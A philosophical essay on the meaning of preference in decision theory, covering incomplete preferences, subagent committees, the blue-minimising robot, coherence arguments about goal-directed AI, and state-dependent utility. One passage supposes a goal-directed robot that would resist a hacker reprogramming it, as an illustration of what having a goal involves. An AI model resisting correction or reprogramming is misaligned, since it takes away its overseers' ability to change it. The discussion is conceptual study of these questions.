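Johanna Thoma's criticism goes deeper, because she doubts that preferences in decision theory are mental states. She defends the behavioural reading, on which a preference is only what the agent does or would choose. One objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. A robot with *w* = 3 might stay put because it wrongly registers the door as locked, although it prefers to deliver. Thoma's answer (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) is to describe the options as the agent sees them. This robot did not see delivering as an option, so its staying put is no evidence of how it ranks delivering. She accepts that the description of the options then depends on the agent's beliefs, but holds that preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour.

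In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (2021), Thoma challenges the idea that everyday explanations of behaviour require the mental reading. Someone may drink coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting, to keep her nerves steady. To give her one stable ranking, a theorist has to distinguish coffee on a calm morning from coffee before a meeting, and likewise for every other circumstance that might matter. Thoma doubts that people have mental rankings of options described in such detail. Hausman replied that people's choices are no more detailed, since we observe only coffee one day and tea the next, so both readings have to idealise. He added that people have preferences between things they have never had to choose between, so a behavioural theorist must appeal to what they would choose if they believed they had the choice. In his view, a disposition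 that depends on a belief in this way is already a mental preference.

Hausman did accept Francesco Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences, in the form of dispositions that depend on beliefs, even though something different produces those dispositions in people. His own mental account then covers only human preferences. Because the wiki's definition applies to any entity, that concession probably matters more for it than who is right about human preferences.

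### When neither option ranks higher

Suppose the robot's designers could not agree on an exact *w*, only that it lies between 3 and 6, and programmed the robot to rank one option above another only if it scores higher at both ends. The robot then ranks a delivery with a 10 ml spill above staying put, and staying put above a delivery with a 40 ml spill. When the spill is 20 ml, it ranks neither option higher, because the delivery scores 4 if *w* is 3 and −2 if *w* is 6.

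This differs from a tie. To tell the two apart, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on making AI agents safe to shut down, checks whether slightly improving one option makes a person prefer it. If someone is indifferent between two envelopes that each contain three dollars, adding a dollar to one will make her prefer it. But someone who cannot choose between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown will probably still be undecided if the accountant's salary goes up slightly. Thornley says she has a *preferential gap* between the two careers.

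We can apply the test to the robot by reducing the spill from 20 ml to 19 ml. A robot with *w* = 5 was indifferent at 20 ml, because delivering scored 10 − 10 = 0. At 19 ml, delivering scores 0.5, so it delivers. For the robot with a range, the scores for delivering become 4.3 and −1.4, so it still ranks neither delivering nor staying put higher. But it ranks the 19 ml delivery above the 20 ml one. No utility function can represent these rankings, because it would have to give staying put the same number as both deliveries, which would make the two deliveries equal.

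Some gaps in a person's ranking would close if she thought for longer, and others seem impossible to close. The Encyclopedia also describes rankings that a person could complete in several ways, where nothing yet determines which she will adopt. The robot's ranking is of this kind, since any *w* from 3 to 6 would complete it.

The ranking does not determine what the robot should do in a gap. A natural rule is to allow any option that does not rank below another available one, which here allows both. The robot might then choose at random, as Thornley wants his agents to do when their options differ in how soon the agents get shut down. But by choosing at random, the robot could give up a 20 ml delivery for staying put, and later give up staying put for a 30 ml delivery. Neither option in each swap ranks above the other, yet the robot ends up with a worse plan than it started with, at both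 ends of the range. Thornley argues that an agent can avoid such losses while keeping its gaps, for instance by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth proposed in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that an agent in a gap might instead keep whatever it already has. He imagines an agent that will not swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. It behaves like a committee of two *sub-agents*, one that wants pepperoni and one that wants mushroom, each with its own utility function and a veto. No one can drain its money by offering swaps back and forth, because one member always refuses. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, and that it needs only finitely many members when there are finitely many options.

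The robot fits this description well. Its committee has a lenient member with *w* = 3 and a strict member with *w* = 6. If the robot is standing still, the strict member vetoes a delivery that would spill 20 ml. If the robot already plans to make that delivery, the lenient member vetoes cancelling it.

The robot's behaviour therefore depends on where it starts, whereas the friend reached the airport from any address. The robot still steers to some extent. It abandons a plan that would spill 40 ml, as every member favours, and it swaps a 30 ml delivery for a 20 ml one when it can. But if someone cancels its 20 ml delivery, it does not start again. In Flint's terms, it moves towards a set of acceptable plans and does not correct a disturbance that shifts it from one of them to another. By the wiki's definition, it prefers being somewhere in that set but has no preference among the plans in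 it.

The committee model doesn't cover every case. One commenter asked what the agent would choose if it had no pizza and someone offered it either topping. Wentworth answered that the preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on the agent's internal structure. Another commenter pointed out that the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the veto. If the mushroom member could sabotage the whole agent whenever it lost, the same two members would produce different behaviour. Wentworth largely agreed. So the sub-agents, like the robot's goals, don't determine the agent's preference by themselves. It also depends on how they make decisions together.

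Four years later Wentworth changed his mind about whether such committees last, after Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that the members would do better to make a deal. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the argument with pizza toppings, but it also applies to the robot. Suppose the robot has three possible plans: take a bumpy route and spill 30 ml, take a smooth route and spill 20 ml, or stay put. Occasionally it gets a chance to swap its current plan for a particular alternative. Both members prefer the smooth route to the bumpy one, but the robot may not get a chance to swap directly between them. The lenient member blocks a swap from the bumpy route to staying put, and the strict member blocks a swap from staying put to the smooth route.

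They could agree to let each of these changes happen in one extra run out of ten. The robot would then stay put as often as before, but in a tenth of its runs it would take the smooth route instead of the bumpy one. By the scores in the table, the lenient member would gain an average of 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3 points per run, and the strict member would gain 0.1 × (−2 + 8) = 0.6. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members will keep making such deals until no gaps of this kind remain and the committee acts like a single agent with one utility function.

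They present this as a sketch and list its weak points. The members have to agree on the probabilities and need a way to make the deal binding, and their bargaining may break down. The argument also shows a benefit to the *members*. A robot that has a range for *w* but no members to gain or lose may not have the same reason to close its gaps.

### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection to treating preferences as the measure of what people care about. They call preference a *thin* concept, because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Honesty, beauty and health are *thick* concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Someone who knows only that Sam's household ranks a 20 ml spill above going without coffee doesn't know why. The family may mind spills because they stain, or because someone could slip. If the robot's route changes from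 a carpet to a tiled staircase, it needs to know which reason applies to decide what to do, and it can't learn that from how the family ranked earlier spills.

They also object that using a utility function means assuming people can always weigh their values against each other. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Some people may have no ranking of these options, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. They propose modeling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and acts on the resulting order.

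The best reply starts from the second stage of that model, which produces an ordering, possibly with gaps. This is very close to what the wiki's editors called preference. Their objection about weighing values is a reason not to insist on a utility function, but it doesn't rule out an ordering with gaps. A preference doesn't state the reasons behind it, but in the full sense it ranks every possible course of events, including spills on carpets and on staircases. A family that worries about stains would rank some of these differently from a family that worries about falls, so most differences in values would show up somewhere in the ranking.

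But nobody could write that ranking down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of comparisons between whole histories of the world would be impossibly long, and that any list short enough to use would give little guidance in a new case. Anyone who wants to predict or serve the family has to learn what they value and work out the ranking from that. Two people could also rank everything alike for different reasons. One might tell the truth out of respect for others, and the other because she thinks it her duty to God. It would be odd to say that they had the same values, even though they would have the same preference.

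## The blue-minimising robot: dispositions without a goal

Unlike the delivery robot, which had aims to combine, a simpler machine may have no aims. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. It is programmed only to move forward a set distance, sweep the camera around, average the colour of the pixels, and fire the laser if the blue component passes a threshold. It stops to fire at the part of the scene that registered as blue, then carries on.

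Someone watching the robot would probably conclude that it exists to rid the world of blue objects. Perhaps a hospital uses it to destroy cancer cells marked with blue dye. Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot doesn't fire when its camera passes over the projector, because grey is below the threshold. When the camera reaches the hologram, the robot fires through it, with no effect. It does this every time it enters the room, although shooting the projector would get rid of the blue.

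Next he fits a lens that inverts colours, so yellow things look blue and blue things look yellow. The robot doesn't try to stop whoever fits the lens, unless that person is wearing blue. Afterwards it shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone. If a side module gives the robot human-level intelligence, the module can learn how holograms work, notice that the robot now shoots yellow things and even be ashamed of it, but the program runs as before.

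Alexander concludes that it was a mistake to call the robot a blue-minimiser. One could patch the description to say that the robot minimises whatever its present visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms. He compares this to overfitting a curve, which means fitting a line so closely to past observations that it no longer predicts new ones. In his view the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and it isn't maximising or minimising anything.

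Commenters on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* tried to find a preference that would fit the robot's behaviour. One suggested that it at least prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another imagined putting a blue-tinted mirror in front of it, so that it would shoot itself and never shoot again. That doesn't quite refute the suggestion, since a destroyed robot doesn't see blue either. But suppose the robot knows that its camera is indestructible and its gun is not. It still fires at the mirror, and from then on it sees blue and can't shoot. Perhaps, then, it prefers to see blue and *try* to shoot. But it would also fire if the shot were going to damage its program so that it never tried again. One commenter then agreed that no goal described what it did.

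### Where the wiki's statements disagree

The oldest wording on the LessWrong Wiki requires an entity to push reality into some state across many contexts. In ordinary rooms the robot does reduce the amount of blue, wherever the objects stand. A commenter, Richard, thought this was enough for the robot to have a goal. In control theory terms, the robot controls the number of blue objects, with a target of zero, and fires the laser to close the gap. Richard argued in reply to Alexander that pointing to the program doesn't show that the robot has no goal, any more than pointing to its atoms would. If some blue objects can withstand a laser, the robot is still a control system and has merely met a disturbance it can't overcome.

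He is right about the program, but a chess computer also only executes instructions, and it is still useful to say that it is trying to win. Failure doesn't show that the robot has no goal either, because the friend driving to the airport would fail if the car ran out of petrol. But the robot fails even when it has the means to succeed. It could fire its laser at the hologram projector in the room, but it never does. With the lens fitted, it can still destroy blue objects as well as before, but it destroys yellow ones instead.

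Alexander made a similar point in his reply. A robot whose real goal was to kill terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because more terrorists would then survive. If the blue robot had the goal of minimising blue, we would likewise expect it to resist changes to its lens or its code, but it follows its program and lets anyone make them. Another commenter suspected that Richard would put the goal in terms of *perceiving* less blue. By Alexander's definition of a goal, a robot that wanted this would shoot its own camera once and then stay still.

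So by the steering test, the robot has no preference for less blue. The later revision of the wiki page gives a different answer, because it describes preference as the sum of an agent's goals and dispositions. This robot has no goals and one disposition, so by this definition its preference is that disposition. It can be written as a ranking in which firing comes above not firing whenever the camera registers blue. The ranking orders actions rather than states of the world, and it is the same with or without the lens.

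One way to reconcile the statements is to read the oldest wording as a condition for having a preference, and the later revision as a description of what a preference includes. Suppose the friend has a habit of never turning across oncoming traffic. He still gets to the airport, but anyone who wants to predict his route needs to know about the habit as well as the destination. The habit counts as part of his preference because he is already steering toward the airport. A disposition in something that isn't steering toward anything, like the robot, would not amount to a preference. The wiki's editors did not spell this out, but without some such condition the "sum total" reading would give a preference to everything that behaves in any way.

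### A utility function for anything

The same problem arises for utility functions. The money pump is one of several *coherence arguments*, which try to show that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility or accept avoidable losses. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a line of thought that uses these arguments to predict that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had argued that this doesn't follow. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

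The first premise sounds surprising, but it is easy to prove when nothing restricts what a utility function may depend on. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, including what the agent has observed and done, and let *a* be an action it could take next. Then define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the camera registers blue, then grey, then blue. The robot fires, moves on and fires again, scoring 1 for each step that follows its program, for a total of 3. Any other sequence of actions departs from the program at least once and scores 2 or less, so the robot maximises U. A rock maximises a similar function that rewards it for lying still. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above all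 others.

Money pumps don't rule such functions out, because the stamp collector who paid thirty cents to get her own stamp back might enjoy the trading. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace compares this to buying a return plane ticket. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the trip. An agent that only twitches might likewise be "a creature of more refined tastes" that cares about the whole sequence of its movements.

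We could rule out U by letting utility depend only on snapshots of the world, and not on how they came about or what the agent did, but this would rule out too much. People care about histories as well as end states, and the restriction would also exclude the traveller's wish for a trip and the delivery robot's rule against making a mess on the way.

A better reply is that U is uninformative. Writing it down means listing everything the robot would do and adding that it gets a point for doing it. By the description-length test, this is always slightly longer than the program alone. U also makes no new predictions. If someone puts a green filter over the camera, we can find out which action U rewards only by working out from the program what the robot will do. The friend's goal, by contrast, passed the description-length test and made new predictions.

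Given this reply, U is no reason to credit the robot with a preference. Shah never claimed that the robot had one, so the reply doesn't refute him. He used the twitching machine as an example of something that fits a utility function although it seems strange to say that it prefers anything. His point was that such a fit is too easy to get to be evidence of a goal. The reply builds on this point by adding a requirement that isn't in the theorem, that the function should make the behaviour easier to describe or predict.

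Anyone who expects AI systems to have goals therefore needs a further premise, such as that people will build machines to get things done, or that training will reward machines for their results. Shah thinks people may well build goal-directed machines, but he treats this as a claim about people, not a consequence of the mathematics. Grace argues that coherence arguments create some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't guarantee it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection.

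The twitching machine also shows a limit to the reply about description length, because "it wants to twitch" is about as short as "it twitches", so comparing lengths barely distinguishes them. We can distinguish them by disturbing the machine. Something that wanted to twitch as much as possible would protect its power supply and mend a broken cable, whereas a motor connected to a random number generator stops when the cable breaks. A defender can still say afterwards that the machine wanted to stop at that moment, but could not have said so beforehand.

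### Planning in a world of coloured cells

In the discussion under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, proposed a robot that behaves the same way as Alexander's but plans. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the cell's colour, and its utility function counts blue cells as bad. This robot seems to meet even the stricter condition on LessWrong's current *Optimization* page, since it predicts outcomes and ranks them. Yet it steers the real world no better than Alexander's robot, because Dai stipulated that the two behave the same way. Dai asked what it "actually wants", given that the world is not such a grid.

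One commenter answered that the robot wants less blue in its grid. If nothing in the utility function requires the grid to match reality, tampering with the camera would work as well as using the laser. That might be true of a robot whose model included its own camera, but Dai's robot models only cells, so it could not plan to tamper with the camera. Another commenter's answer seems closer. The robot wants to take whichever action will leave the fewest blue cells according to its current model, and this rule probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world. The commenter added that looking for a better translation makes little sense, because the robot would never agree to adopt it.

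The commenter steven0461 rejected the question, arguing that the robot doesn't care what it actually wants, whereas humans do and have additional structure that lets them ask. If his own picture of the world turned out to be badly wrong, he could say that he had some guesses about what he wanted but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. On this view, the way to work out someone's preferences is to ask a system that the person would trust to answer, rather than to look at what the person seems to be trying to do and do it better. One reply under Alexander's post concluded that our values come from our being philosophers, not planners. Another pointed out that people's values would then differ greatly, because philosophical intuitions vary much more than basic desires.

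The most effective objection to steven0461 imagines another robot that, when asked who should decide what it wants, gives a thoughtful speech about a version of itself that is smarter and kinder to strangers. Then it goes back to shooting blue things. It uses the words steven0461 would use, but they have no influence on anything it does. His account must therefore require that the extra structure can change the agent's behaviour. The intelligent module in Alexander's robot does not meet this requirement. One commenter said that if someone replaced his motor cortex with the robot's program, he would conclude that he had lost control of his body, not that he had begun to care about blue.

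Alexander doubted this. He claimed, without giving a source, that when surgeons stimulate the motor cortex and a patient's arm moves, the patient often makes up a reason, such as an itch. If a module produces made-up explanations for whatever the body does, those explanations would be poor evidence of what the agent prefers. The commenter replied that he might be fooled for a day or so but would then notice that his explanations were false.

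### Goals that explain actions

Another commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* suggested finding an agent's goals by using a *dependence*, a rule that gives the outcome of each action the agent might take. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a LessWrong post on decision theory, explains that an ordinary control problem comes with this rule already stated, along with how undesirable each possible outcome is. The commenter works in the other direction, starting with an action A and some fact O and judging how much the dependence A → O explains about A. The more it explains, the stronger the case that O is one of the agent's goals.

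Suppose that at one junction on the way to the airport, the left turn leads to the terminal and the right turn to the river. The friend goes left. If roadworks reversed the two, he would go right. His choice depends on which turn leads to the airport, so arriving there is a good candidate for his goal. The robot's actions don't depend on their results in this way.

| Situation | What would reduce blue | What the robot does |
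|---|---|---|
| Blue object in the room | Shooting the object | Shoots the object |
| Hologram of a blue object | Shooting the grey projector | Shoots the hologram |
| Inverting lens on the camera | Shooting blue objects, which look yellow | Shoots yellow objects, which look blue |

The way to reduce blue changes from row to row, but the robot's rule stays the same, so the effect of its shots on the amount of blue doesn't explain where it aims. The camera reading explains every shot by triggering it. To be a goal, it would have to explain the shots through their effect on the reading. The commenter drew this distinction explicitly to separate goals from the psychological drives and physical laws that also influence what an agent does.

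The proposal also excludes U, which rewards the agent for doing whatever it does and so makes the action its own goal. If the agent does *a*, then *a* happens, but this is trivially true of every action it could have taken, so it can't explain why the agent chose one of them. This seems a stronger answer to the triviality objection than the one about description length, because it identifies what is wrong with U rather than showing only that U is wasteful.

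The method works only while the agent's action is still uncertain, because someone who already knows what the agent will do has nothing left to explain. The commenter admitted that this was the confusing part. Another reader asked how one could recover these dependences by watching a black box from outside. The agent may also be mistaken about them. If nobody has told the friend about the roadworks, he will turn left and end up at the river. The commenter held that an agent's mistakes are irrelevant, and that an agent with a badly wrong picture could be said to optimise a world that is not ours. That is a reasonable description of Dai's robot and its grid, but it is too severe for the friend, who still wanted to reach the airport even though he didn't know about the road closure. The commenter later reported under Alexander's post that a draft of the fuller account was "just no good", and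 turned to improving the necessary mathematical skills first.

### Makers and what they make

Alexander also imagines that the Department of Homeland Security built the robot to attack terrorists who wore blue uniforms and had no access to holograms or lenses. He calls it "a confusion of levels" to attribute the department's goal to the robot, because the goal was lost as soon as someone turned it into code. One commenter would still speak of the robot's goal by analogy, since the robot and its designers work towards the same end, as long as everyone remembers that only the designers intend it.

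Living things show the same gap, though no one designed them. Natural selection favours better replicators, but the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* describes evolution as ultimately a statistical fact about which ancestors reproduced. It doesn't follow that their descendants are trying to reproduce. The page quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who hold that organisms are better thought of as "adaptation-executers" than as maximisers of fitness, which is roughly success in passing on genes.

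The wiki's example is taste. People who eat too many calories and too few vitamins don't begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, as they would if their taste buds were trying to maximise fitness. Our ancestors were often short of calories, so a liking for sugar and fat helped them survive, and the liking persists where food is plentiful. The robot behind its lens is similar, since its response is the same but what triggers it has changed.

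One can defend the older picture by saying that organisms maximise the fitness they *expect*, and that their expectations are out of date. They would then do this by executing adaptations, just as a chess computer tries to win by executing instructions. This defence works tolerably well for an animal in a strange environment, but less well for people who use contraception. Some of them may raise their fitness by having fewer children and looking after them better, but others choose to have none, knowing what that means for their genes. To count this as maximising expected fitness, one would have to define "expected" so loosely that it fitted any behaviour, which is the fault that made U useless.

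However, organisms can still have goals even if they don't have evolution's. In a later essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander distinguishes between two things that evolution built into animals. Some are mechanical rules, such as growing towards light, or mating with anything that has a red dot on its back. Others are drives such as hunger, which animals work out how to satisfy in different situations. For example, evolution gave Alexander hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and taking out a slice of Swiss cheese.

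A dab of red paint would fool an animal that follows the red-dot rule, just as the hologram fools the robot. But a hungry person who bites into wax cheese spits it out and looks for something else, and if the fridge is empty she goes to the shop. In the steering sense she prefers to be fed, whether or not she wants children.

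## A choice between two roads: why preference includes beliefs as well as values

A hungry person who finds the fridge empty goes to the shop because she believes it is open. If she thought it was closed, she might knock on a neighbour's door instead, though she would be just as hungry. The LessWrong Wiki counts an agent's prior as part of its preference because two agents with the same values can make opposite choices if their beliefs differ.

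### The same values and different choices

A traveller reaches a fork in the road and will sleep at the first place she comes to. She values a good inn at 3, a plain inn at 2 and a barn at 0. The upper road has only good inns and barns, and the lower road has only plain inns and barns. She doesn't know how common each kind is.

Suppose she thinks they are equally common. The upper road then gives her an even chance of a good inn or a barn, and its expected utility is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. The lower road's expected utility is (2 + 0)/2 = 1, so she takes the upper road.

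Another traveller gives the places the same utilities but believes that 10 per cent of them are good inns, 45 per cent plain inns and 45 per cent barns. So she expects good inns to make up only 0.1/0.55, or about 18 per cent, of the places on the upper road. The upper road's expected utility is then 0.3/0.55, or about 0.55. The lower road is still worth 1, so she takes it.

If she had thought the three kinds equally common, the upper road would have been worth the average of a good inn and a barn, and the lower road the average of a plain inn and a barn. Anyone who prefers good inns to plain ones would then take the upper road, whatever utilities she gave them, so different utilities could not have produced her choice. If preference is supposed to determine how an agent ranks its actions, it therefore has to include the agent's probabilities.

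Hausman, who distinguishes beliefs from preferences, could say that the travellers have the same preferences among places to sleep and different beliefs about the district. This explains their choices equally well. But it assumes that an agent's beliefs and values are separate, and the agent's choices may not show how to tell them apart.

### Two explanations of the same bets

Suppose someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. She might think rain and dry weather equally likely, or she might think rain much more likely but have little use for money on wet days, when she stays at home.

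| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of £1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rain likely: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of £1 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If utility is proportional to money on each kind of day, a ticket that pays £*x* in the rain and £*y* in the dry has an expected utility of 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* on both explanations, so we can't use any bet on the weather to tell the explanations apart.

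Economists call utility that varies in this way *state-dependent*. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general rule. Let π(*s*) be the probability of each state of the world *s*, and let *u* be the utility of a payoff. Choose any positive number γ(*s*) for each state, and let E(γ) be the average of these numbers, weighted by π. Then replace the probabilities and utilities with

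new probability of *s* = π(*s*) × γ(*s*) / E(γ)

new utility in *s* = *u* / γ(*s*)

When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, γ(*s*) cancels, so every bet keeps its place in the ranking. In the table, γ is 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids this problem because its gambles come with probabilities attached. The statistician Leonard Savage developed the usual method of deriving probabilities from choices. His 1954 theorem gives each agent that satisfies his axioms a single prior. Karni points out that this prior is unique only by the convention that the same payoff has the same utility in every state. No choice the agent makes could show that the convention is false, and without it infinitely many priors fit the agent's choices.

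Traders use this freedom when they price financial contracts. Suppose investors think a crash has a probability of 0.2, and £1 is worth twice as much to them in a crash as otherwise. A trader can treat £1 as equally valuable either way and raise the probability of a crash to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third. This gives the same prices, even if nobody believes a crash is that likely.

### Mr Smith's bets

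The difference matters when someone wants to know what an agent believes. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops an example that the game theorist Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mrs Smith is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, and she would like to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets.

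Suppose Mrs Smith's husband thinks she is as likely to die as to live. £*x* is worth *x* to him if she lives, but only *x*/2 if she dies, because he would be downhearted and enjoy everything half as much. He then values a bet that pays £1 if she lives at 0.5, and one that pays £1 if she dies at 0.25. His bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and by Savage's convention they imply a probability of two thirds that she lives and one third that she dies. Mrs Smith would conclude that her husband is fairly hopeful, when he actually thinks her chances are even.

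If her death would devastate him so much that money meant nothing to him, the mistake is worse. He would give nothing for a bet that paid out on her death, so Savage's method assigns her death a probability of zero. His preferences among these bets also satisfy every axiom.

Sometimes the problem does show up in his bets. Suppose that as a widower he would become more cautious, so that £*x* would be worth √*x* to him instead of *x*. He can choose to win £100 if she dies, or £100 on an event that covers a fifth of the cases in which she lives, which has a probability of 0.1. The bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think her death is the less likely event. If the prize is £9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, and he seems to think the opposite. This reversal breaks one of Savage's axioms. Baccelli adds that it isn't irrational, since a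 man needn't have the same attitude to risk whether his wife lives or dies.

Mrs Smith needs to separate Mr Smith's beliefs from his utilities, though someone who only wanted to predict his bets could use the products of the two. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices. For instance, one could ask Mr Smith how he would bet if he knew that exactly half of these operations succeed. If he would still value £1 on survival twice as highly, the difference must come from his utilities, and his real bets then imply even odds. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed axioms that yield probabilities and state-dependent utilities together. Relying on answers to hypothetical questions means giving up the purely behavioural reading of preference, because such answers are not choices.

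Karni later tried to separate beliefs from values using choices alone, by including actions that change the odds. For example, someone may diet to reduce her risk of a heart attack and also buy health insurance. If the insurance pays exactly enough to make up for a heart attack, she gains nothing from preventing one, so a bad blood test gives her no further reason to diet. An observer who finds this pattern in her choices can tell which payments leave her equally well off in sickness and in health, without assuming that equal sums do.

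This seems to be an improvement, but it works only if such payments exist. Perhaps no sum would compensate Mr Smith for his wife's death. Where the method works, separating beliefs from utilities correctly can also improve predictions. Karni cites work on insurance showing that an insurer who describes a customer's present choices correctly, but attributes them to the wrong beliefs and utilities, may misjudge what she will choose after receiving new information.

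Beliefs and values are also easier to separate for some agents that don't maximise expected utility. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen shows that under general models of how people respond to unknown odds, their choices often identify both their beliefs and their values. So the wiki's one example, an expected utility maximiser, is a kind of agent whose beliefs and values are especially hard to tell apart.

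### Shouldness

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, rewrote expected utility so that probability and utility play matching roles. Let *p* be the probability of an outcome and *u* its utility, and define

*q* = *p* × *u*

For an event, meaning a set of outcomes, let *P* be the sum of the *p*'s and *Q* the sum of the *q*'s. The event's expected utility is then

expected utility = *Q* / *P*

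For the traveller who thought the three kinds of place equally common, *p* is 1/3 for each, and *q* is 1 for good inns, 2/3 for plain inns and 0 for barns. The upper road has *Q* = 1 and *P* = 2/3, which gives 1.5 as before. The lower road has *Q* = 2/3 and *P* = 2/3, which gives 1.

Nesov called *Q* "shouldness". With finitely many outcomes, we can add a constant to the utilities to make them all positive, and rescale them so that the *q*'s add up to 1. *Q* then obeys the same rules as a probability and responds to evidence in the same way. If the traveller learns that the district has no barns, she sets both *p* and *q* for barns to zero and rescales the rest, and the ratio of *Q* to *P* still ranks her options correctly.

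Nesov concluded that the prior is an integral part of preference, and that someone who adjusts probabilities is adjusting "half of preference". He also inferred that nobody can fully solve the problem of choosing a prior without considering values, which are complicated. The formula supports the first claim, at least for a ranking of actions. His inference about choosing a prior is less secure, because there might be good reasons to favour one prior over another that have nothing to do with what anyone wants.

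### Mixing probability with utility

The two measures can also mix. Choose four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and replace *p* and *q* with

*p*′ = *a* × *p* + *b* × *q*

*q*′ = *c* × *p* + *d* × *q*

Write *V* for an event's expected utility, *Q*/*P*. Adding up the new measures over the event and dividing gives

*V*′ = (*c* + *dV*) / (*a* + *bV*)

For any two events E and F, a little algebra then gives

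*V*′(E) − *V*′(F) = (*ad* − *bc*) × (*V*(E) − *V*(F)) / [(*a* + *bV*(E)) × (*a* + *bV*(F))]

The new probability of E is *P*(E) × (*a* + *bV*(E)). If the new probabilities are all positive, both factors in the denominator are positive. The difference on the left then has the same sign as the old difference whenever *ad* − *bc* is positive. So under those two conditions the agent keeps every preference it had, although its probabilities and utilities have both changed.

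Nesov used a special case, with *p*′ = α*p* + (1 − β)*q* and *q*′ = β*q* + (1 − α)*p*, and gave the condition as α > β. Here *ad* − *bc* equals α + β − 1, so the correct condition is α + β > 1. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, Nesov's condition is met, but every preference is reversed.

Karni's rescaling is simpler because tickets don't affect the weather, so only the products matter. A choice of road affects which places the traveller can reach, and the formula has to divide by *P*. Changing *p* and leaving *q* alone could change her ranking of the roads.

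This freedom belongs to the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*. In his theory an agent ranks events, including its own actions, which also have probabilities. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, interpreted a theorem on when probabilities and utilities exist for such a ranking, and restated another on how far the ranking determines them.

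### The two roads

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, developed a geometric version that he credits to his colleague Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow that goes *P* units across and *Q* units up. The arrow's slope is the event's expected utility, so a higher slope means a better event. Rotating the whole diagram changes all the slopes but keeps their order, as long as no arrow passes the vertical. Demski calls this the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

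His example is another choice between two roads. The traveller thinks she is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left road leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right road to badlands full of bandits (−1). In Right World, the right road leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left road to a swamp (−0.5). She doesn't yet know which road she will take, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25.

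For the left road, *Q* is 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and *P* is 0.5, so its expected utility is 0.25. The right road's expected utility is −0.25, so she goes left.

Now turn the diagram by 30 degrees. The new measures are

*p*′ = 0.866*p* − 0.5*q*

*q*′ = 0.5*p* + 0.866*q*

For the golden city, *p* and *q* are both 0.25, so *p*′ is 0.092 and *q*′ is 0.342. The city is now worth 0.342/0.092, or about 3.73. The four new probabilities add up to 0.866. Dividing both measures by that total makes the probabilities add up to 1 and leaves the values unchanged.

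| World and road | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left: golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right World, left: swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Left World, right: badlands | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, right: village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Left road overall | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Right road overall | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

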